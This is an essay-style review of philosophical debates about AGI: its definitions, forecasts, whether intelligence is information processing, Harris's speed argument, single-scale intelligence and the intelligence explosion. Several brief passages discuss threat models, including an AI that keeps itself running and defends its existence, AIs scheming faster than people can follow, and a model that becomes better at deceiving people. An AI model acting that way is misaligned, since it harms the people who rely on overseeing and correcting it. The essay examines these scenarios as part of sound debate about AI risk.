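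Most of the philosophers who responded in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* questioned the reasoning more than the evidence. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible conversation, would pass any typed test without being intelligent. He thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. When a person answers well, we can assume that they do it roughly as we do, but we can't assume this about a machine. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but not if you know that a lot of people have been making convincing fakes.

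The look-up table shows that good behaviour isn't the same as intelligence, but not that it is poor evidence of intelligence, because the table would be larger than the visible universe and nobody could build it. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can do the job in much less space. But whether language models are unintelligent is the question at issue, so this can't count as a separate argument. He also said that no level of performance would convince him by itself. His point matters less to anyone worried about what a machine might do, because a table that always contained the winning move would beat us whether or not it was intelligent.

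Other objections were about equivocation. Chen and colleagues argue that a machine doesn't need a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it only spoke to us by radio. Will Conner replied that we would call it *intelligent*, while their conclusion is about *general* intelligence, which might require more. Daniel Story noticed that they accuse their critics of an "anthropocentric bias" after defining general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien doesn't meet their definition. They could reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, but whether that works depends on what "cognitive" covers. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly complains that their comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because a person could agree that chatbots are generally intelligent in a modest sense and deny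 that they are what AI companies have promised to build.

Conner also suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues had already argued that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent if it answered them correctly. Conner thought this argument was much too hasty. The two sides seem to agree about what the models of early 2026 did, since Chen and colleagues accept that the models didn't form independent goals. They disagree about whether to call such systems generally intelligent. Either way, an argument about danger has to distinguish systems that only answer questions from systems that pursue their own goals, because the two can't do the same things.

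Definitions of general intelligence also differ on whether learning speed matters. Children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, though, the faster learner is more intelligent.

### Does general intelligence exist?

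Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does, which Yann LeCun holds. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our own generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said we are bad at chess, for example, because we don't have enough memory to search through all the possible continuations. He had made the same point more gently in a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, explaining that his team at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

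Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he thought brains were extremely general, because in theory a system like the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

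Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis would disappear if they stopped using the word "general". LeCun can accept that people have learned to do a huge variety of things that evolution didn't prepare them for. Hassabis can accept that this variety is a tiny part of everything a mind could do, and that we do some of it badly. LeCun is comparing what people can do with all possible tasks, while Hassabis is comparing it with what other animals and older machines can do.

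Hassabis's appeal to computing theory is weaker than his examples. He accused LeCun of confusing generality with universality, but then defended generality by comparing brains to Turing machines, which are universal. The chip in Deutsch's washing machine is also universal, yet it will never learn chess. Kenny Easwaran, another of the philosophers at Daily Nous, suspects that much of the talk about general intelligence illegitimately mixes human intelligence with Turing's idea of universal computation. Easwaran accepts that people are more general than thermostats, and probably than many animals. But he thinks that many other animals, and some organisations and AI systems, are so unlike us that neither is more general than the other, because each can do things that the other can't.

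The two men do disagree about some facts. LeCun said that people who expected AGI within a year or two were deluded, and that models that break the world up into tokens would never reach it. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis also said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). Later that year he expected it within two to three years, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

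### How definitions change forecasts

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones reports that their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the group asked instead about machines that could do every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. In both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt it. There is therefore no obvious reason for the 69-year gap, and much of it probably comes from the wording.

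Legg's forecasts show the effect of a definition more clearly, because the same person made them at the same time. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Either date could accurately be quoted as "when Legg expects AGI". In November 2026 he raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

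The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more demanding standard, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Both dates are conditional on it happening this century. They are about two decades later than Legg's date for minimal AGI, partly because the definitions differ. A system could do what most people do and still be worse than a very good lawyer, and a single occupation that AI was slow to master would delay the date, since the standard covers all of them.

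The definitions probably don't explain all of it. Hassabis's standard is also demanding, since he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein test" of whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Yet his date is close to Legg's. So he and the superforecasters very likely disagree about how fast AI will improve, and on that question the superforecasters' recent record is poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's proofs.

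### Is the term worth keeping?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. People keep disagreeing about whether a country is a democracy even when they agree about how it is governed, partly because calling it a democracy is a form of praise. Aguilera Briones thinks "AGI" works similarly, because calling a machine AGI both describes it and credits someone with an important achievement. He predicts that better evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument by itself.

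He doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that the people who disagree recognise a shared example, as painters of rival schools might all admire Rembrandt. Human beings are the obvious example of general intelligence, but LeCun denies that even we have it. "AGI" may just be ambiguous. If so, people could end most of the disputes by saying which definition they are using. They often don't, probably in part because the term carries prestige. For example, Brockman could have said, accurately, that Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but that claim would have made far fewer headlines.

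If Aguilera Briones is right, people would go on arguing about a contested term like AGI however capable machines became, so their continuing disagreement doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu makes the popular argument that it does, reasoning that people would have stopped arguing if a machine had really crossed the threshold.

The usual defence of the term is that a word can be useful without a sharp boundary, as "bald" is even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man has to lose to be bald. Chen and colleagues admit that any precise threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases, such as a human being on one side and a pocket calculator on the other. This is a good defence of using the term in conversation, or as a name for what a group of researchers hope to build, but it doesn't help us classify Astra. Baldness varies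 along a single scale, while Astra is far above most people in mathematics and below a child in some other things, so where it stands depends on which abilities we count.

Arguments about the dangers of AI often don't need the term AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer and produce germs that could cause a pandemic, one that can attack power grids and banks, one that can keep itself running and defend its own existence, and one that can do all of AI research without people. Each is defined by what it can do, so people can look for evidence of it directly. An AI that could shut down a country's electricity would be dangerous even if its AGI score were lower because it couldn't keep time to music.

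## Is intelligence the same as information processing?

An argument about the dangers of AI can avoid the term AGI and still depend on an ambiguous word, such as "intelligence". In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris said that anyone who doubts that superintelligent machines are coming must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that we will go on improving our intelligent machines, and that humans are probably nowhere near the peak of intelligence. If all three are true, he concluded, we are building "some sort of god".

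### What the first assumption supports

Harris defends the first assumption by pointing out that our brains are made of atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects. This shows that physics allows intelligent objects, but not that anyone could make one out of silicon. Stomachs are made of atoms too, and a computer running a perfect model of a stomach wouldn't digest food. The idea of information processing helps his argument because the answer to a sum is the same whether a person, an abacus or a chip works it out. If thinking is more like doing sums than like digesting food, the material doesn't matter.

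The assumption doesn't imply that a system that processes more information is more intelligent. Music consists of vibrations in the air, but playing it louder doesn't make it better. A video encoder, which compresses film for storage or transmission, takes in about 1.5 billion bits per second when it handles uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second. A chess grandmaster who chooses one of 30 legal moves produces only about 5 bits per move, but is more intelligent than the encoder.

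We can test Harris's argument by replacing the word "intelligent" with a definition. If it means "able to process a lot of information", he has shown only that machines will process more information than we do, which they have done for decades. If it means "good at reaching goals", the conclusion is alarming, but the argument needs the further premise that people will find the kind of processing that makes a system good at reaching many different goals. Harris could say that his second assumption covers this, because intelligence is so valuable that people will keep looking for it. This prediction is reasonable, and AI research since 2016 has supported it, but it doesn't follow from what intelligence is.

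Harris also said that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will get us there eventually. But progress can continue forever without reaching its goal, as when a runner covers half the remaining distance every minute. Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but Harris needs his third assumption, which treats intelligence as a single scale, to argue that anything higher is possible.

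Pinker accepts the first assumption but is much less worried than Harris. He thinks brains achieve intelligence through information, computation and control. He describes knowledge as patterns in matter or energy that correspond systematically to states of the world, and reasoning as physical operations that transform those patterns while preserving the correspondence. On this account, intelligence depends on which patterns a system has and what it does with them, as well as how many it processes.

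Deutsch agrees that the brain is a computer, but he told Harris that people who expect superintelligent machines wrongly think of IQ as a matter of hardware. He thinks IQ is "just knowledge of a certain type" and that creativity is also a kind of knowledge. By "creativity" he presumably meant the program that makes someone creative, since an ability isn't knowledge by his own definition. Adding hardware to a machine without that program would make it faster, but it still couldn't create explanations.

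### Information with and without meaning

"Information" has more than one technical meaning. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) dealt with the engineering problem of reproducing in one place a message selected in another. A telegraph has to work whatever its messages mean, so he left meaning out of his theory. In it, the amount of information in a message depends on how many other messages the sender could have chosen. If a teleprinter has 32 equally likely symbols, each one carries 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32.

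In Shannon's theory, a message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation vs. Information Processing*, give the example of an experiment with two possible outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001. The likely outcome carries about 0.00014 bits and the unlikely one about 13.3 bits. A string of nonsense can therefore carry more information than the word "avocado", if the nonsense is less likely. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to Shannon's theory, warned readers not to confuse information in this sense with meaning (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*). If someone shuffled all the letters in a medical library, each page would carry more Shannon information, because jumbled letters are harder to predict, but doctors could learn nothing from it.

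Semantic information depends on what a signal stands for. Piccinini and Scarantino divide it into two kinds. Signals carry natural information through a physical connection, as smoke does about fire and certain spots do about measles. This kind can't be false, because if a patient doesn't have measles, his spots don't carry the information that he does. Signals carry non-natural information by convention, so three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake. Knowledge in Deutsch's sense has to include semantic information of some kind, since a jumble of letters is neither true nor useful.

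A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms, so the strip carries natural information about the temperature. A video encoder processes Shannon information by using the fact that each frame is largely predictable from the one before, and it works the same way on a lecture about penicillin as on a film about cats. Unintelligent devices therefore process information in both senses.

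### Is computation the same thing?

Near the end of his talk, Harris says that information processing is the source of intelligence and that the basis of intelligence is some appropriate computational system, as if these were the same claim. Piccinini and Scarantino argue that computation and information processing are different. They define digital computation as the processing of strings of digits according to general rules. A digit is a state that the system can reliably distinguish from other states, and it needn't stand for anything. A computer can reverse a string of nonsense as easily as "avocado". Computation needn't produce Shannon information either. Most steps in a computer program can have only one result, so that result has a probability of 1 and carries no bits.

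A system can also process information without digital computation. The thermostat's strip, for example, bends continuously and has no digits. Piccinini and Scarantino define a much broader notion, "generic computation", which covers any process that depends only on differences within its signals, not on what the signals are made of. They think brains perform generic computation, but that nobody has settled whether brains perform digital computation.

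So the fact that the brain processes information doesn't by itself show that a digital computer could do the same job. In Walker's dialogue with him and Pinker, Deutsch filled this gap by arguing that even if some of the brain's work depends on chemical reactions and hormones, a universal computer could simulate those as accurately as we like. He accepted that having to simulate them might make the task much harder. His argument supports Harris's claim that machine intelligence is possible, but it doesn't establish how much computing power would be needed.

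### Do brains process information at all?

The psychologist Robert Epstein thinks intelligence is not the same as information processing. In his 2016 essay *The empty brain*, he claims that we are not born with information, rules, representations or memories and never develop them. People have abandoned earlier comparisons of the mind to flowing fluids, clockwork and the telegraph, and he expects them to abandon the comparison with computers too.

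Epstein thinks the comparison depends on a bad argument: all computers can behave intelligently, all computers are information processors, so everything that can behave intelligently is an information processor. This argument is invalid. The same reasoning would show that everything that can swim is a bird, because all swans can swim and all swans are birds. But Harris and most people who study the brain don't argue this way. They have separate evidence, such as nerve signals that vary with what a person sees and hears.

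Epstein also describes a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill from memory, then draws it again with a real one in front of her. The first drawing is always far worse, though she has seen thousands of dollar bills. Epstein concludes that her brain contains no stored image of one. His other main example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. According to research he cites, the player just keeps moving so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line against the background, rather than estimating the force and angle of the hit and calculating where the ball will land.

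These examples are good evidence against the idea that the brain stores exact copies and does physics calculations on them, but they don't show that it processes no information. Epstein accepts that someone who had never seen a dollar bill would have drawn something quite different, so seeing dollar bills left a change in the student's brain that depends on what the bills look like. By Piccinini and Scarantino's definition, that change carries natural information about dollar bills, though not in much detail. The baseball player is like the thermostat, because both use a signal from the world to correct what they are doing, without an internal model of the ball's flight or the room.

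David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Epstein on Harris's podcast. *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (Nautilus, 2016) reports that he agreed that people tend to compare the brain to their latest technology, but thought Epstein had confused the everyday meanings of "information" and "computation" with the technical ones. In the technical sense, information is a reduction in uncertainty, which researchers can measure. Engineers have used these measurements to build cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, and robotic limbs that people control with their brains. It would be hard to explain why these devices work if brain signals carried no information.

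Krakauer's reply is convincing, but it gives Harris less support than he needs, because telephones also reduce uncertainty. Broadening the definition of "information processing" makes it more certain that brains do it, but that fact then tells us less about intelligence. Epstein's view does little to weaken Harris's conclusion. If Epstein were right, Harris couldn't use the brain as an example of intelligent information processing. But Epstein's first premise is that computers can behave intelligently, and someone worried about what machines will do could accept everything Epstein says about brains.

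### Twenty thousand years of work in a week

Harris's most concrete argument is about speed. He imagines an AI no smarter than an ordinary team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he thinks the AI would also think a million times faster and do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work every week. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a million weeks is about 19,165 years. By the same ratio, he adds, being six months ahead of competitors would be like being 500,000 years ahead.

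The comparison between circuits and thoughts is less reliable. Many of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons are active at the same time, so a machine that works one step at a time might need many more steps to have the same thought. If it needed a thousand times as many, it would think only a thousand times faster than we do, and would do about 19 years of human work in a week. That would still be an enormous advantage, so the exact ratio isn't the main weakness in Harris's argument.

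Pinker raises a bigger problem in the dialogue with Deutsch. Nobody can work out everything about the world by pure thought, so we have to investigate it, and the world limits how fast we can do that. For example, to find out whether a treatment works, doctors have to run a trial and wait to see what happens to the patients. Pinker therefore thinks it unlikely that an AI could quickly come to know and do everything.

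A small amount of waiting makes a big difference. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which the researchers spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. A machine that thinks a million times faster does all the thinking in about 54 seconds, but it still has to wait 10 weeks. The project goes slightly less than ten times faster. In general, if a fraction w of the time is waiting and the machine does the rest k times faster, the whole project goes 1/(w + (1 − w)/k) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For a machine that thinks a million times faster, it gives these results:

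| Share of research time spent waiting | Overall speed-up | Research done in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 weeks |
| 10% | just under 10 times | about 10 weeks |
| 1% | about 100 times | about 2 years |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 times | about 19 years |
| None | 1,000,000 times | about 19,000 years |

Harris's figure is correct only for the last row. But even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, because it would mean a decade of medical research every year. And if a machine planned so well that it needed only a tenth of the experiments, the project's 10 weeks of waiting would become one week, and the speed-up would be nearly a hundredfold. Better planning can't shorten an individual experiment, however. If doctors want to know how many patients are alive five years after a treatment, they have to wait five years.

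### Work that needs few experiments

Deutsch agrees with Pinker about experiments. In the same dialogue, he says that people expect runaway progress because they imagine an AI improving its own hardware. He argues that this would require science, which would take time however fast the AI could think. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could design and build a new generation of chips overnight.

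The objection is weaker against a machine that improves its own software, and Deutsch thinks software is what matters. He told Harris that an AI is "a kind of program" and that creative programs will be able to design better ones. If he is right that an ordinary computer could run an AGI, the most important improvement needs no new hardware.

Software development can also involve waiting. A programmer can often test a small change in seconds, but testing a new way of training a large AI model requires training one, which can take weeks on thousands of chips. A machine that thinks faster doesn't make those chips run faster, though it might find a test that needs less computation.

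Mathematics needs even less from the outside world, which helps explain why AI systems have already solved famous problems there. Where scientists know the laws well, a machine can also replace some experiments with simulations. An engineer can test a wing in simulated air, for instance, because the equations for airflow are known. But a simulation only works out the consequences of what its makers put into it. Nobody in 1900 could have discovered nuclear power by simulating uranium, because nobody knew the laws that govern its nucleus.

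Machines can also be copied. A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, while a copy of a program starts with everything the original has learned. A thousand copies could each pursue a different line of research, and if each needed a one-month experiment, all the results could be ready in a month. But the copies would need a thousand sets of equipment, they might all have the same idea, and copying wouldn't help much when each experiment depended on the result of the last.

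The argument from speed is therefore strong for some kinds of work and weak for others. Harris warns that a superintelligent machine could wage war with unprecedented power, "whether terrestrial or cyber". Attackers can look for weaknesses in software by running it, so a machine that thinks much faster could have most of its advantage in cyber war. The machine would have to wait for tests, materials and factories, as people do, to invent and manufacture a new weapon.

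### Could people keep up?

Deutsch's main answer to the argument from speed is that people can use the same technology. In his conversation with Harris, he said that we have been increasing our memory and speed for thousands of years, first with language and writing and now with computers, and that brain implants could take this further. Harris asked him to imagine AIs as teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents, so that each week gives them 20,000 years to scheme. Deutsch replied that before they have done 20,000 years of thinking, they will have done one year. He thinks that at that point they would want to take us along with them. Even if they were five years ahead, he thinks we could adopt their ideas if those were better than ours and try to persuade them if they weren't.

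At Harris's ratio, the teenagers would be a year ahead after 32 seconds and five years ahead in under three minutes. Harris put it less exactly, saying that all this could happen within minutes or hours. Deutsch answered that machines that take years to do this will come before machines that take minutes, and that people will be able to add the same technology to their brains.

This depends on the order the technologies arrive in. In his TED talk, Harris argued that building a superintelligent AI is probably easier than understanding the brain well enough to connect the two, and that competing companies and governments will do the easier thing first. He suggested to Deutsch that we might even need a superintelligent AI to tell us how to make the connection. Deutsch found this implausible but didn't say it was impossible. When Harris pressed him, he distinguished what must be so from what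 is available to us "if we play our cards right". The universality of computation implies at most that people could keep up, and whether they will depends on engineering and politics.

So far the order has been closer to what Harris expected. Machines can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the implants Krakauer described carry signals into and out of the brain without making anyone think faster. People can still use fast machines as tools, as Deutsch says, but Amdahl's law also limits how much faster they can work this way. If people have to spend 10 weeks of a 100-week project reading and checking the machine's work, the project can't go more than ten times faster, and a machine that didn't wait for them would finish sooner.

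## Is intelligence a single scale on which machines can pass us?

When Harris assumes that humans are probably nowhere near the peak of intelligence, he is treating intelligence as a single quantity, like height. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both drawn it as a line, with a mouse near one end, a village idiot and Albert Einstein close together some way along, and superintelligence far beyond them. The picture suggests that a machine that took decades to reach the village idiot's level could pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

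Claims about machine intelligence differ in how much they assume about the scale. The claim that machines will pass us requires only an order, in which each mind is above or below every other. The claim that the village idiot is close to Einstein also requires distances, as on a thermometer. The claim that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person requires a true zero as well. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) discusses a claim that machine intelligence grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and reasonably asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true.

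### What the general factor shows

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Psychologists summarise this pattern with the general factor, or g. Roughly, g is the weighted total of test scores that accounts for the most variation in people's scores, usually 40–50%. If ten tests all have a correlation of 0.45 with one another, the best weighted total accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.45)/10, or about 50%, of the variation, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated.

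The correlation between people's scores on different tests doesn't show that they have a single general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistic from g as a cause. One rival theory is that each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores on two tests correlate because the tests share some of those processes. Another is that abilities help each other to develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words.

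Pinker defends the use of g in psychology but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, from 2022, Pinker compares g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but we can't learn how engines work from that correlation, and an engineer could still put a huge engine in a car with no radio. Early AI programs were specialized in the same way. Deep Blue could only play chess, and Pinker points out that by the 1970s a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. If we compared many such programs, we would have no reason to expect the best at one task to be good at the others.

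### Do language models have a general factor?

Language models resemble people more than those programs in this respect. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, common sense, history and law. Every test correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.73. Krakauer's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one dominant factor in models' scores.

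| Study | Models | Tests | Variation the main factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.45, five tests would give 56% and ten would give 50%. One earlier analysis of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these factors correlated with one another.

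Benchmark scores are correlated partly because models have improved over time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main factor still accounted for 77% of the variation. In another of his comparisons, its share fell from 92% for eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for four later ones, after companies began training models specially for reasoning, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

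Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects everything a model does, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because companies work on all of them for customers who want models that can do many things. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second factor. This factor separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, from several of OpenAI's models. The pattern fitted what Anthropic had been working on, but these Claude models came before the ones that produced Claude's mathematical results of 2026.

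The two explanations imply different risks. In a deep world, training a model only to write better software might also make it better at deceiving people. In a contingent world, the model would get better at deception only if its training included something similar. That could still happen, because companies that want a model to do everything may train it on nearly everything.

Ilić and Gignac aren't sure they measured intelligence. Many of their tests require school or professional knowledge, so the general factor may mostly reflect how much a model has learned. They call this "achievement", which is close to what Cattell called crystallised intelligence.

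### Strange intelligence

Even if we can rank language models, we may not be able to place people in the same ranking. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence is not a single scale. If it were, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but nobody knows how. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that machines will think differently from us without ranking above us.

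Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, in what it does or in how it works inside. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest we have met. A strange intelligence can be far better than us at some things and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake doesn't prove a system is unintelligent, since optical illusions fool us too. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

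*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls current AI systems "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. In *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people and models on one scale. Most people got nearly perfect scores on abstract puzzles and did little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models did the opposite. A single scale could not rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, and a version with four scales predicted the scores much better.

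On those four scales, the best models were ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, about level with skilled non-specialists at long practical tasks, and behind experts at abstract puzzles. These positions are rough because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker. The researchers also finished just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier models at learning unfamiliar games.

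Any single ranking of such different systems is partly arbitrary. Suppose a person scores 5 for mathematics and 5 for persuasion, and a machine scores 9 and 2. If both abilities count equally, the machine's average is higher, at 5.5. If persuasion counts double, the machine's average falls to about 4.3, below the person's 5. But a machine that scored 9 for both would rank above the person however we weighted the two abilities. So machines could pass us even without a single scale, by being better at everything. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

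Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that surpasses us in every way is unlikely, because machines work so differently from us that we will probably keep some advantages. Kelly adds that a general-purpose system can't outperform specialised ones, since engineers always have to make trade-offs. That argument looks weaker now that general-purpose language models have proved theorems that no specialised program had proved.

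Keeping some advantages over machines wouldn't make us safe from one that could shut down a country's electricity. The machine's strangeness might even make it more dangerous because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, it is easier to miss what a mind is doing if it works in unfamiliar ways.

### Pinker against Aaronson

Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed about whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose, so he thinks there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expects "just better and better gadgets", and accuses people who worry about superintelligence of treating intelligence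 as a "wonder stuff" that a mind can have more or less of.

Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but he gave the example of a machine that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, along with thousands of copies. He thought they would soon leave the rest of us with little intellectual work except understanding their ideas and carrying them out.

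Pinker replied that in many fields Einstein was not exceptional. Einstein's plan for preventing war was a world government, and thinking of it in seconds wouldn't have made it a better plan. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in finding a correct theory, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, for instance, searching a thousand times faster lets a scientist consider theories only about ten symbols longer. Aaronson answered, rightly, that his sped-up Einstein already had the real Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through the possible theories. Pinker's other objection, which he also makes to the argument from speed, is much stronger: science has to wait for experiments.

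In the second round, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can imagine them and would recognise them if we saw them, but no single kind of body produces flight, great strength and X-ray vision. Aaronson replied that anything we would recognise is at least a coherent idea, so the question is whether it could exist, and he saw no reason why it couldn't. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the size of our brains, and our ancestors had no need to understand algebraic number theory. When Pinker stressed how hard it is to automate even one task, such as driving, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why a single device would ever play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations.

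Events since 2022 favour Aaronson's comparison. Pinker expected different tools for different jobs, and observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email. A single model can now write letters, develop software and prove theorems. Pinker is still right that calling these models intelligent doesn't explain how they do this or predict which task they will fail at next. He and Aaronson don't need the word "superintelligence" to disagree about whether machines will one day do everything important that we do, much better than we can. Aaronson asked whether such a machine would still be just a tool.

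### Is "better equipped" enough to be dangerous?

Aaronson's machine has no talent that the real Einstein lacked. Some critics of the word "superintelligence" think it could never mean more than that. They say a machine might be faster than us, remember more and share everything it learned with its copies, but it would still be an ordinary mind with better equipment. In the same way, a crane can lift far more than a person but is still only lifting. They add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. Deutsch's claim that no higher kind of mind is possible leads to much the same view.

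Suppose they are right, and consider a program with 10,000 places where there might be a security flaw. Its defenders can check 100 places a day, so they need 100 days. An attacker that works in the same way but checks 100,000 a day needs less than two and a half hours. It can get in first without thinking of anything the defenders couldn't have thought of. Similarly, an explanation that takes a year to follow is no use to someone who has to decide today. A difference in degree can therefore be enough for a machine to defeat us.

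The distinction still affects what people can do about the danger. If a machine could have thoughts that no human could follow, checking its plans might be hopeless. If it only thinks faster, people can make it wait while they check, or get other machines to help. The critics have given a reason to think people could manage the danger, but not that it is small.

### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician and a colleague of Alan Turing, described in 1965 an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass us at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design an even better machine, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets this out as an argument with three premises:

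1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows that a disaster or a deliberate ban could prevent any of the steps. The argument for the third premise comes from Good. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any they could design. Since they designed the first machine, the new one can be better than the first. The same reasoning applies to the new machine.

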